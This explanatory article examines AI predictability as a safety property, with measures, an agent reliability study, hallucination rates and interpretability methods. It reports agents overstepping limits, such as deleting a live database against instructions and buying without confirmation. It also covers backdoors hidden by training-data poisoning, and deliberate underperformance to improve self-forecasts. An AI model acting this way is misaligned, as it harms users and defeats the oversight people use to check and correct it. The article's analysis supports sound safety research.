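# Predictability of AI systems as a safety property: opacity, non-linear behaviour and manipulable data

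## What it means for an AI system to be predictable

The predictability of an AI system is the extent to which someone can say, before the system acts, what it will do or whether the result will be acceptable. Suppose a retailer uses an AI system to handle refund requests. The system reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, and then pays, refuses or passes the case to an employee. The manager who switches it on has read its instructions and tried it on a few hundred old cases, so she can predict fairly well what it will do about a kettle that arrived with a cracked lid. She is much less sure what it will do when a customer wants money back for half of a bundle bought with an expired voucher, and unless she tested that request, she finds out only afterwards. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a trade-press report, describes courts, regulators and insurers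 making businesses pay for such surprises when chatbots fill gaps with invented answers that sound like policy.

### Networks, agents and risk

How much the manager can know in advance depends on how the system works, and systems like this one run on neural networks. A neural network turns an input into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, and repeats this through many layers. A large language model, the kind of network that reads and writes text, has billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand. A training program compares the network's outputs with examples, called the training data, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. The developers choose the data, the layout of the network and the measure of error, but not the rules that the finished network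 follows. An engineer can't point to a line in the network that holds the thirty-day limit, as was possible in an older refund program.

The network's behaviour depends on its weights and its input. For the refund system, the input includes the company's instructions, the customer's message, the order record and anything else the surrounding software supplies. The system is also an agent, which means it acts through tools over several steps instead of only returning text. Each action changes what it reads next, so misreading an order number in the first step can lead to a payment to the wrong person in the fourth. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists failures of real agents, including an assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase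 without the required confirmation from the user.

Engineers usually measure risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 cases a month and wrongly pays out $20 in one case out of a hundred. The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.01 × $20, or $2,000 a month. A second agent with the same caseload makes only one kind of error, which costs $50,000 and happens once in 250,000 cases. Its expected loss is also $2,000 a month. The manager will notice the $20 errors within a week and can budget for them. The $50,000 error happens about once in two years, and if such errors occur independently, there is a 92% chance that a two-month trial won't include one.

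Agents often resemble the second case. Most of their failures are benign and some are catastrophic, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026). Rabanser and colleagues also compute safety from the probability of a violation and its expected severity. They leave it out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time.

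### What there is to foresee, and for whom

In the definition most useful for safety, from *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) treat predictability as how fully anyone can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" The definition covers correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones. A system can work exactly as designed and still produce a result that nobody wanted or could have foreseen when they deployed it. Suppose a retailer's policy grants a refund for any parcel lost in the post, and its AI agent pays a customer who has reported forty lost parcels since January. Every payment follows the policy, so a search for bugs would find nothing.

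Answering Taddeo's question in full would mean forecasting the exact action, including the wording of the reply, the sum and the order of the steps. This is often impractical, and it can defeat the purpose of generative systems, which people use partly to get things they could not have produced themselves. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which set out to found a research area under that name, proposes forecasting validity instead, meaning a measurable verdict on a result, such as correct, safe or within policy. A client who orders a marketing speech from a language model may want surprising sentences but still want to predict whether the speech will keep to the outline and avoid insulting the audience. A validity predictor is a person or model that estimates such a verdict without doing the task. The retailer could build one that estimates the chance that the agent will handle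 each incoming message within policy, and sends the messages with a low chance to staff.

A user cannot work out from an average success rate when a system will succeed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an expected performance of 62.5%. One system's success depends on how winding the road is, another's on how thick the fog is, and two more depend on both in a fairly regular way. The remaining two follow no pattern that a simple formula captures. An owner whose car has trouble only with bends can check a map before setting out, while an owner whose car fails in no visible pattern has only the average to go on. A system's validity envelope is the set of conditions under which someone can predict, with small error, that it will give valid results. The first owner can find that envelope and stay inside it.

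Besides predicting an AI system's exact action or judging whether the result will be acceptable, an observer can predict what the system will not do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) calls a system weakly predictable in a changed situation if there is at least one decision that an observer can prove it will not take. The proof has to hold for every internal model of the world that fits the system's past behaviour, given certain assumptions about how such models relate to behaviour. A system is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. Weak predictability gives a safety engineer most of what they want if the excluded decisions are the dangerous ones. For example, the retailer could accept an agent whose replies nobody can predict, provided that it never refunds more than the customer paid.

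All of these are forecasts, which differ from explanations after the fact. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel to its destination, where what matters is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure. An engineer may work out from the logs which forged receipt led the refund agent to pay a fraudster, but this helps the manager only if it gives her a rule she can apply before the next payment.

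Predictability depends on the observer as well as the system, so the same agent can be more predictable to one person than to another. Its developer has the weights and training records, the retailer has test results, and the customer has only a chat window. Someone who has secretly tampered with the agent may predict it better than any of them. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked 20 online workers what understanding an AI system meant to them, and most brought up predictability unprompted. The study also divides the feeling of being able to predict a system into several facets. Two are named after terms from the theory of uncertainty, where epistemic uncertainty is the part that better information would remove and aleatory uncertainty is the part due to chance. The feeling can be wrong, since a user who has seen an agent succeed fifty times may feel sure of it on a request where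 it fails.

Predictability is a safety property in the ordinary sense that it helps people avoid harm. It does not make a system safe by itself, since an agent that overcharges every customer is fully predictable and still harms them. In program verification, "safety property" has a technical meaning. It is a formal statement that some bad event never happens in any run of a program. Weak predictability comes close to that, but predictability in general does not.

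### Determinism, reliability, explainability and control

A system can be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input, without being predictable. Cryptographic hash functions, which turn a file into a short string of characters, are deterministic, but nobody can say what string a new file will give without running the function. Language models usually add some randomness when they choose words. Switching it off makes the refund agent more repeatable, but the manager still does not know how it will answer a message it has never received.

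Rabanser and colleagues treat predictability as one part of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and safety, a division they take from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. They define predictability more narrowly than Taddeo and colleagues do, as whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success. They also argue that frequent failures can be better than rare ones if people can see the frequent ones coming and the rare ones take them by surprise. For example, one refund agent might mishandle every order in a foreign currency, a tenth of the total, while another mishandles one order in a hundred with no pattern. The first fails more often, but the retailer can quickly fix the problem by sending foreign-currency orders to staff. The argument assumes that somebody can act on the forecast. If every order had to go through the agent, the second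 would be the better choice, unless its rare mistakes were ruinous.

People can also predict an AI system's behaviour without being able to explain it. A clerk who has watched the agent handle two thousand cases may be able to tell which ones it will get wrong without knowing why. Conversely, a fluent explanation of a past decision may be of little help in predicting later ones. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that language models can imitate human explanations without giving the real cause.

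Controllability is the ability of the responsible people to keep a system within set limits and to correct or stop it in time. A predictable agent can still be out of control in some respects. The manager might know for certain that the agent will pay twice whenever the bank's confirmation arrives late, yet have no way to recall the money. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats predictability as a precondition of control, which seems right for close supervision but too strong for simple limits. A payment service that blocks every refund above $100 works even if nobody can predict what the agent will do, although somebody had to foresee that large refunds were the danger. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control more widely, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Success by luck does not count, so a manager whose agent happens to have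 a good month has not shown that she controls it.

### Where the idea comes from

Predictability became a topic of its own through work on military systems. In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel started from the widely held view that AI should do what people expect of it, and for intelligible reasons. He asked what predictability and understandability mean in that demand. Diplomats constantly used both terms when discussing autonomous weapons, but UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced the study, acknowledged that there was still "significant ambiguity" about them. Two years later, Taddeo and colleagues widened the subject from weapons to national security as a whole, and from the machine to the team of people and machines that uses it. They also argued that designing, building and deploying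 an AI system involves so many people and stages that nobody can account for every source of error in advance.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, covers the three causes of unpredictability that concern engineers most. Under explainability, the first entry in its list of risks inherent in the technology, the official English text says that the "black-box or grey-box inference process" of deep learning makes outputs unpredictable and hard to trace, so people struggle to correct them quickly or to assign responsibility. Under robustness, it says that deep neural networks are normally non-linear and large, which leaves them susceptible to changing environments and malicious interference and can lead to decision errors. Under data, it warns that attackers may poison training data, distorting the model's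 probabilities and reducing its accuracy and reliability. Only the explainability entry uses the word "unpredictable". As one remedy, the framework calls in general terms for continued improvement in both explainability and predictability, but it gives no method for measuring either.

A second version followed in September 2025. It keeps the first version's overall structure and adds five levels of risk and a category for wider social effects such as job losses, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, stress that the document is not itself binding, but they expect it to shape binding technical standards. They also point to new passages on loss of human control, which suggest countermeasures such as circuit breakers.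 According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the technical measures still include explainability and now also include adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs designed to fool it.

### Three ways to foresee behaviour

TC260 lists opaque inference, non-linear networks and corrupted data together without deriving them from a common idea. Work on predictability helps connect them, because each hazard obstructs one of the three ways to forecast a system's behaviour. Opaque inference makes it hard to read the mechanism, non-linear networks make it hard to reason from nearby tests, and corrupted data makes it hard to trust that the tested cases are representative.

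The engineer read the older refund program's mechanism when she opened the code, found the thirty-day rule and, without running anything, worked out what would happen to a return on day thirty-one. A system is opaque when an observer cannot work out from its internals why it acts as it does or what it will do next. A reader may be able to inspect every weight in a network and still learn nothing about how it will handle vouchers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, judges that this opacity makes it prohibitively difficult to predict reliably how sufficiently large and complex networks will react across varied scenarios.

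If the manager cannot read the agent's mechanism, she can still predict its behaviour from tests of similar cases. The agent correctly handled a $40 refund for a cracked kettle, so she expects it to handle a $41 refund for a cracked teapot the same way. This inference holds as long as small changes in the case make small differences to the outcome. In non-linear behaviour, the size of an effect is not proportional to the size of the change that caused it. If the effect varies gradually, her predictions suffer little because similar cases still have similar outcomes. Abrupt jumps make her predictions unreliable, since changing one word in the customer's message can turn a refusal into a payment, and she cannot foresee this from tests of cases on either side of the jump.

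Or she can use statistics to predict how often the agent will succeed, rather than what it will do in each case. She draws 1,000 cases at random from last year's files, finds that the agent handled 990 of them properly, and expects about 99% next month. She can do this without understanding the network, and even if its behaviour isn't smooth, as long as next month's cases resemble the sample and the data are what she thinks they are. Accidents can break the second condition, data integrity, as easily as attackers can. A colleague may load an outdated returns policy into the system the day after the test. An attacker may have altered the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in the customer's message. If none of the 1,000 old files contains the phrase, the agent can pass the whole test with the backdoor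 in place, and the attacker can choose when to trigger it.

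## How predictability is measured

Suppose the retailer's manager is testing two refund agents, and each handles 90% of requests properly. The first fails on every request written in Spanish, a tenth of the total, while the second fails on a random tenth. The manager can send the Spanish requests to her staff, as she could with the foreign-currency orders, but she can't tell in advance which requests the second agent will get wrong. A useful measure of predictability has to distinguish between the two agents.

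### The loss of the best forecaster

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* measures how well anyone could have forecast the results. Before the agent handles a request, a forecaster states the probability that the outcome will be valid, which here means within policy. Afterwards a scoring rule turns the gap between forecast and outcome into a number, the loss. The agent's unpredictability, Q, is the lowest average loss that any forecaster in a given group can reach. For an agent that keeps no memory between cases, the formula is:

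Q = min E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ], with the minimum taken over every p̂ in F_b

- i is an instance (one refund request), s is the AI system and u is the user.
- V is the validity of the outcome, which is uncertain beforehand, and v is the value it turns out to have, such as 1 for a refund within policy and 0 for any other result.
- p̂ is a forecaster, which assigns a probability to each possible value of V after seeing i, s and u.
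- F_b is a family of forecasters with the same budget b, a limit on the computing power, time, data or other resources that go into building them.
- S is the scoring rule, and E is the average over the cases that occur in practice.

The general version of the formula replaces the single case with the whole history of requests, outputs and verdicts so far, and concerns validity at some later time. This version is necessary when an agent's payments on Monday change the records it reads on Tuesday.

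The scoring rule has to be proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by stating the probability they actually believe. The Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, is proper. If the manager believes that a request has a 0.9 chance of success and reports 0.9, her expected loss is 0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.09. If she reports 1 instead, it rises to 0.10. If the score were the absolute difference, reporting 1 would cut her expected loss from 0.18 to 0.10, so that rule is not proper.

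A forecaster who can see what language a message is in can predict the agent that fails in Spanish perfectly, by saying 0 for each Spanish request and 1 for every other, so the loss is 0. For the agent that fails at random, the best forecast is always 0.9, with a loss of 0.09. If the forecaster can't see the language, the loss is 0.09 for both agents. F_b therefore represents the observer in the formula, and a value of Q means little unless whoever reports it also states what the forecasters could see and how much effort went into them.

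Some loss can remain even for a perfect forecaster. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. Someone who knows this probability still has an expected Brier loss of 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21, because the remaining uncertainty is due to chance. If the agent and the verdicts were deterministic and F_b contained every computable function, Q would be 0, though nobody could find the right forecaster in practice. When the manager measures a loss of 0.09, she can't tell from the number alone whether the failures are due to chance or follow a pattern that nobody has found yet.

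### Reading the score beside the success rate

An agent that fails every time has a Q of 0, because the forecaster predicts 0 for each request and is never wrong. A flawless agent also has a Q of 0, so predictability alone gives no reason to prefer it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore recommends that evaluators weigh expected validity and unpredictability together. The paper compares two entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents attempt navigation tasks. Sparklemotion succeeded more often than Juohmaru, but its successes were much harder to predict, so some users could reasonably prefer Juohmaru.

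The success rate also affects Q. When failures follow no pattern, the lowest possible Brier loss is p × (1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is 0.25 for an agent that succeeds half the time, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. The agent's score therefore improves as its success rate rises, even if individual failures are no easier to predict. Weather forecasters deal with this by comparing a forecast's loss with the loss from always forecasting the average rate. On that comparison, knowing the language of a request removes all of the 0.09 loss for the agent that fails in Spanish and none of it for the agent that fails at random.

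Making a system simpler doesn't necessarily make it easier to predict whether its actions will be correct. If a simple agent refuses every refund request, anyone can predict its next action. But to predict whether a refusal will be correct, the forecaster has to work out whether the customer is owed money, which was the agent's job.

The validity envelope is formally defined by both success and predictability. It is the largest part of the caseload in which average validity is at least ω and the forecaster's loss is at most σ, where the user picks both thresholds. If the manager demands ω = 1 and σ = 0, the envelope of the agent that fails in Spanish covers all the requests in other languages, which make up 90% of her caseload. The agent that fails at random has no envelope, because the forecaster can't pick out any group of requests without failures.

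Because ω applies to an average, it can include cases that the forecaster correctly predicts will fail. If the manager relaxes ω to 0.95, nearly half of the Spanish requests fit inside the envelope, since the successes in other languages keep the average up. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also describes a stricter rule, which accepts a request only if its own forecast probability of success reaches a threshold. Any threshold above 0 excludes every Spanish request. With an imperfect forecaster, raising the threshold makes the accepted cases safer but also rejects more requests that the agent would have handled properly.

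### Using the agent's own confidence

Measuring predictability requires a forecaster. A developer can train a separate model to make the forecasts or rely on human judgement, but the easiest option is to ask the agent how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues did this in their study of agent reliability and scored the answers in three ways.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. The study's calibration score groups results into bins by confidence and is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. If an agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence, that bin has no gap. Discrimination is how well the confidence scores separate successes from failures. Its score is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence.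 The third metric, 1 minus the average Brier loss, is also the study's overall score for predictability.

An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 of 100 requests and reports 90% confidence on all of them. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help the manager find the ten failures. Another agent with the same success rate might report 60% confidence on each success and 50% on each failure. Its calibration score is only 0.59, but its discrimination is perfect, and the manager can catch every failure by checking the cases below 55%.

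The Brier metric gives the less useful agent the higher score here, with 0.91 for the constant 90% and 0.83 for the informative scores. It penalises inaccurate confidence values even when their ranking is right. The formula for Q avoids this problem if F_b includes forecasters who may reinterpret the agent's confidence, reading 60% as certain success and 50% as certain failure. A buyer who sees only one predictability score should therefore ask for separate calibration and discrimination scores.

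### The agent reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench (tau-bench). The 165 GAIA questions they used require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and each has a short factual answer. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated customer, looks up records and makes changes such as refunds and cancellations. It succeeds if the database ends in the right state. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so they used the other 26.

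Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and changed the format of data and tool interfaces. They computed twelve metrics from the results under four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
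| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same types of action equally often |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether runs take the actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady cost, time and similar quantities are between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats, relative to normal accuracy |
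| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Agreement between confidence and success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier | Squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
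| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

For outcome consistency, the researchers doubled the success rate on each task, subtracted 1 and squared the result. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. Five successes and five failures both score 1, because the outcome is the same in every run. The score drops steeply when outcomes are mixed, so an agent with a low score may still succeed most of the time. With so few runs, the score also tends to be a little too high. An agent that succeeds half the time by pure chance would average 0.2, although its score over many runs would approach 0.

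Outcome consistency was low for all the models. The researchers had switched off deliberate randomness wherever the provider allowed it, so much of the variation came from how servers carry out the arithmetic. Low consistency matters in practice because an agent may look capable if testers require only one success in several runs, but undependable if they require success every time. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each independent run will succeed at least once in five attempts 99.97% of the time, but will succeed in all five only 33% of the time. Across runs, agents tended to choose the same types of action but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that larger models have more ways of solving a task.

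Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stayed about the same, and in some of the newest models it got worse. A manager could therefore trust a recent agent's average confidence more than an older one's but still not know which of its answers on GAIA-style tasks to check. The τ-bench result rests on little evidence, because an agent that succeeds on 90% of 26 tasks fails only two or three, and only those failures can show whether its confidence drops when it is wrong.

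On the other dimensions, most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but they differed widely in handling reworded instructions. Recent models broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund. Over the 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.

Predictability differed more than any other dimension between the full set of airline tasks, which includes the faulty ones, and the verified set, mainly because calibration was better on the verified tasks. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and reports high confidence is marked wrong and looks overconfident. Errors in judging whether an answer is correct can therefore make the agent seem unpredictable. The retailer would have the same problem if its staff used an outdated policy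 to judge whether refunds were correct.

### Limitations and the objection from capability

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They used only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, for each benchmark, and another scaffold might produce a different profile. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. Switching off randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use, where some randomness can improve accuracy. The choice of metrics and their weights is partly subjective. Consistency also isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that returned the same ideas every time would score well but be of little use. The study excluded deliberate attacks, so a good score doesn't show that an agent is free of hidden backdoors.

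Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a set period under set conditions. The score proposed by Rabanser and colleagues also doesn't measure that probability. To calculate it for an agent, someone would have to define what counts as a failure, the mix of tasks the agent will meet, and the conditions it must withstand. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody has yet done this, and they offer their metrics as a first step.

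A more fundamental objection is that enough capability makes reliability redundant. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in the limit, as the formula for Q also implies, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. That reply still holds, although the newest models they tested date from spring 2026 and all three companies have since released stronger ones. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led a benchmark of business workflows with a score of 69%.

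The objection is partly right even before that limit, because rarer failures lower the Brier loss whether or not anyone can foresee them. But an agent that handles 10,000 requests a month and fails at random on 0.1% of them has a Q of about 0.001, which looks excellent, even though it makes ten mistakes a month that nobody can anticipate. The Brier score also counts a $20 mistake and a $50,000 one equally. Greater capability solves the problem if it removes the expensive failures too, but a success rate alone isn't enough to tell whether it has.

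### How often models guess

A model can also signal low confidence by declining to answer. Many tests discourage this because they award a point for a right answer and deduct nothing for a wrong one, so a model scores best by always guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that measures both a model's factual knowledge and its ability to recognise the gaps in that knowledge. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and business.

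Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the test's current version, defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported November 2026 rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rate on the current leaderboard is 4%, for both Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

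These rates are shares of the questions a model did not get right. If a model gets 700 questions out of 1,000 right, a rate of 59% means that it answers 177 wrongly and declines or only partly answers the other 123. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and be useless, so the rate has to be read together with accuracy, just as Q has to be read together with validity. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy on the board, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and did not fully answer another 9%. It would then have given a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not get right, but it came first because there were so few of them.

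Describing the wrong answers as guesses is partly an interpretation, because the rate counts them all equally, whether the model's own probabilities favoured them strongly or only slightly. A well-calibrated model that answers whenever it is at least 90% confident will sometimes be wrong, and the rate includes those errors.

The figures also depend heavily on who measures them and how. Artificial Analysis had earlier found a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The November figures come from a revised test that leaves out questions most models had mastered, so the difference between 51% and 59% doesn't show that OpenAI's newer model guesses more. OpenAI itself reported a far lower hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found that the figure had dropped from 4.2% to 2% within one afternoon.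 OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the model's performance. Rates of 2% and 51% for the same model must come from different questions or different ways of counting, so a buyer needs to know which questions were used and how the answers were counted before relying on either figure.

### What self-reported confidence can reveal

An agent's own confidence can help predict whether its answer is right. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports a test of four versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, on reformatting messy data. The largest version was right 69% of the time. A forecaster who always said 69% would have had a Brier loss of about 0.21, where lower is better, while the model's own confidence had a loss of 0.096. If an agent's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones that well on refund requests, the manager can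 let the agent finish the cases it is most confident about and send the rest to staff.

Rabanser and colleagues asked their agents for a confidence score only after each task, which limits how a manager can use it. The score comes soon enough for a draft reply, which an employee can still withhold, but too late for a payment that has already left the bank. For actions that can't be undone, the manager needs an estimate before the agent acts, and the study doesn't show how good such estimates would be.

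Training can also distort a model's confidence. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that language models were becoming better calibrated until developers began training them further on human preferences, which made their calibration significantly worse. Developers may now be training for calibration, which would explain the improvement that Rabanser and colleagues found in recent models, but the companies don't reveal enough about their methods to confirm this. Predictability can also conflict with performance, because a model that has to predict its own success can improve its forecasts by performing worse, for instance by reliably failing tasks it might have solved.

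The agent also lacks information that would reveal some of its mistakes. If a colleague has loaded an outdated returns policy, the agent may follow it correctly, report 95% confidence and be wrong every time. An observer who knows about the new policy can easily predict those failures. An agent can also be well calibrated across its whole caseload but badly calibrated on part of it. The agent that fails in Spanish could report 90% confidence on every request and be perfectly calibrated overall, even though every Spanish-speaking customer got the wrong result.

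## Opacity and what interpretability can recover

An agent's own confidence can miss whole groups of failures, so the manager might hope to catch more of them by looking inside the network. Whether that would help depends on what keeps her from understanding the network.

### Secrecy, expertise and scale

An AI system can be opaque because its developer keeps the details secret, because the observer lacks the expertise to understand them, or because its behaviour comes from interactions among billions of weights that even experts cannot understand. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, build on a 2016 paper by Jenna Burrell and stress that opacity depends on the user as well as the system.

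Disclosure removes the opacity that secrecy causes. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which collects large companies' own statements about AI risks, quotes Citigroup's warning that most developers do not reveal their training data, so users cannot verify it. If the supplier of the refund agent described the agent's training data, the manager might learn that it contained hardly any Spanish, and she could send requests in Spanish to her staff from the first day.

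Disclosure is less useful to an observer who lacks expertise, because she can't understand the documents it gives her. She also needs training, or a specialist to explain them.

A network can be opaque because of its scale, even to an expert who has all the documents. Wood and Rebera point out that a competent engineer may be unable to examine so many connections, and that developers may replace a model within weeks or months, before anyone finishes a full review. Disclosure is still useful because researchers need access to a network's internals to study them. Much of this research uses models such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

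### Why the weights do not give a forecast

Suppose the supplier hands over every weight. An engineer opens the file and finds entries like the example in *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026), where the connection from unit 3478241 to unit 985635 has a weight of 0.95423. A unit is one of the values that a layer computes. The engineer has to know what the two units respond to before this entry can reveal anything about refunds.

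A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a review of the field, discusses a possible explanation called the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent many more features (patterns of activity that stand for concepts) than their layers have units. Suppose a layer had two units but needed to represent an expired voucher, a cracked item and a late parcel. It could use the pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three evenly spaced directions. As long as only one feature is present, the pair of values identifies it. But the first unit responds to all three features, and if its value is −0.5, that could mean either a cracked item or a late parcel.

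In a real layer with thousands of units, each feature is spread over many units and each unit contributes to many features. The hypothesis is unproven for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that units can respond to several concepts even when the layer has enough units to represent each concept separately. Whether or not the hypothesis holds, an engineer can't interpret the network by examining one unit at a time.

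The engineer could check the thirty-day limit in the older refund program against a specification, but nobody wrote one for the rules that the network learned. Even if the engineer found a group of units that became active for returns on day thirty-one, there would be no document explaining what they were for, and some of the network's concepts may have no human name.

The engineer can always run the network on a message and read the reply. Apart from randomness, this shows exactly how the network replies, but only to that message. The retailer can run a copy of the agent on last year's messages but not on those customers have yet to write.

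### Whether a shortcut can exist

Worden argues that nobody, not even a superintelligence, will ever do better than this. In his view, the only possible theory of a large network is a vast, unstructured catalogue of its weights, which can be used only by simulating the network on each input. He compares the network to a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Passing 120 tests would show only that those 120 entries are right, because nothing connects them with the rest of the table. People can trust an ordinary calculator because a short theory of how it multiplies covers every pair of numbers.

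The argument is too strong, because a simple theory can still describe a system with very many parts. A steam boiler contains far more molecules than any network has weights, yet engineers predict its pressure without tracking any of them. The lookup table rules out such a theory only if its entries follow no pattern, and training can produce patterns. Barez and colleagues, for example, mention studies that traced how small networks add integers.

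Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) give a more direct counterexample in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimated a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it. They described the inputs by the average of each value, how pairs of values vary together, and further terms that measure departures from a bell curve. Then they calculated how each layer changes these statistics, layer by layer to the output.

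Their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² to reach an average squared error of about ε² in a network n units wide, while random sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a large enough width and a small enough error target. In experiments on networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, the method beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events being estimated became rarer. Testing is weakest for rare events, such as the $50,000 error that a two-month trial would probably miss.

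These networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs followed a simple known distribution, whereas nobody has a formula for the messages customers send. The method also gives averages and probabilities, not the reply to a particular message. It disproves the general claim that people can learn about a network only by running it, but Worden's description still fits the refund agent. Nobody has a theory of a large language model that could prove, for instance, that it will never refund more than the customer paid.

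### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Interpretability researchers look for partial theories of what a network has learned. Barez and colleagues note that many studies assume such understanding makes systems safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. The main methods support claims of different strengths.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations, the values its units take on a given input, and predicts some property of the input or the behaviour. A researcher could record the refund agent's activations on 1,000 messages, half of them with forged receipts, and train a probe to tell the two kinds apart. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, probes detected almost perfectly whether a planted trigger was active. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. A probe might detect a forged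 receipt from the agent's activations even when the agent pays the refund.

A sparse autoencoder searches for features that researchers haven't specified in advance. It converts the activations h into a longer list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and then uses z to compute ĥ, an approximation of h. In the basic version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Ideally, the voucher, the cracked item and the late parcel would each have a separate entry in z, which researchers could name by looking at the inputs that activate it.

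Researchers have extracted millions of features from large models in this way. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, expressed the hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety" and show whether a model that seems safe in training will stay safe in use. Features learned from text alone also responded to images, which was an encouraging sign, but the study cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may have no causal role in the model's behaviour.

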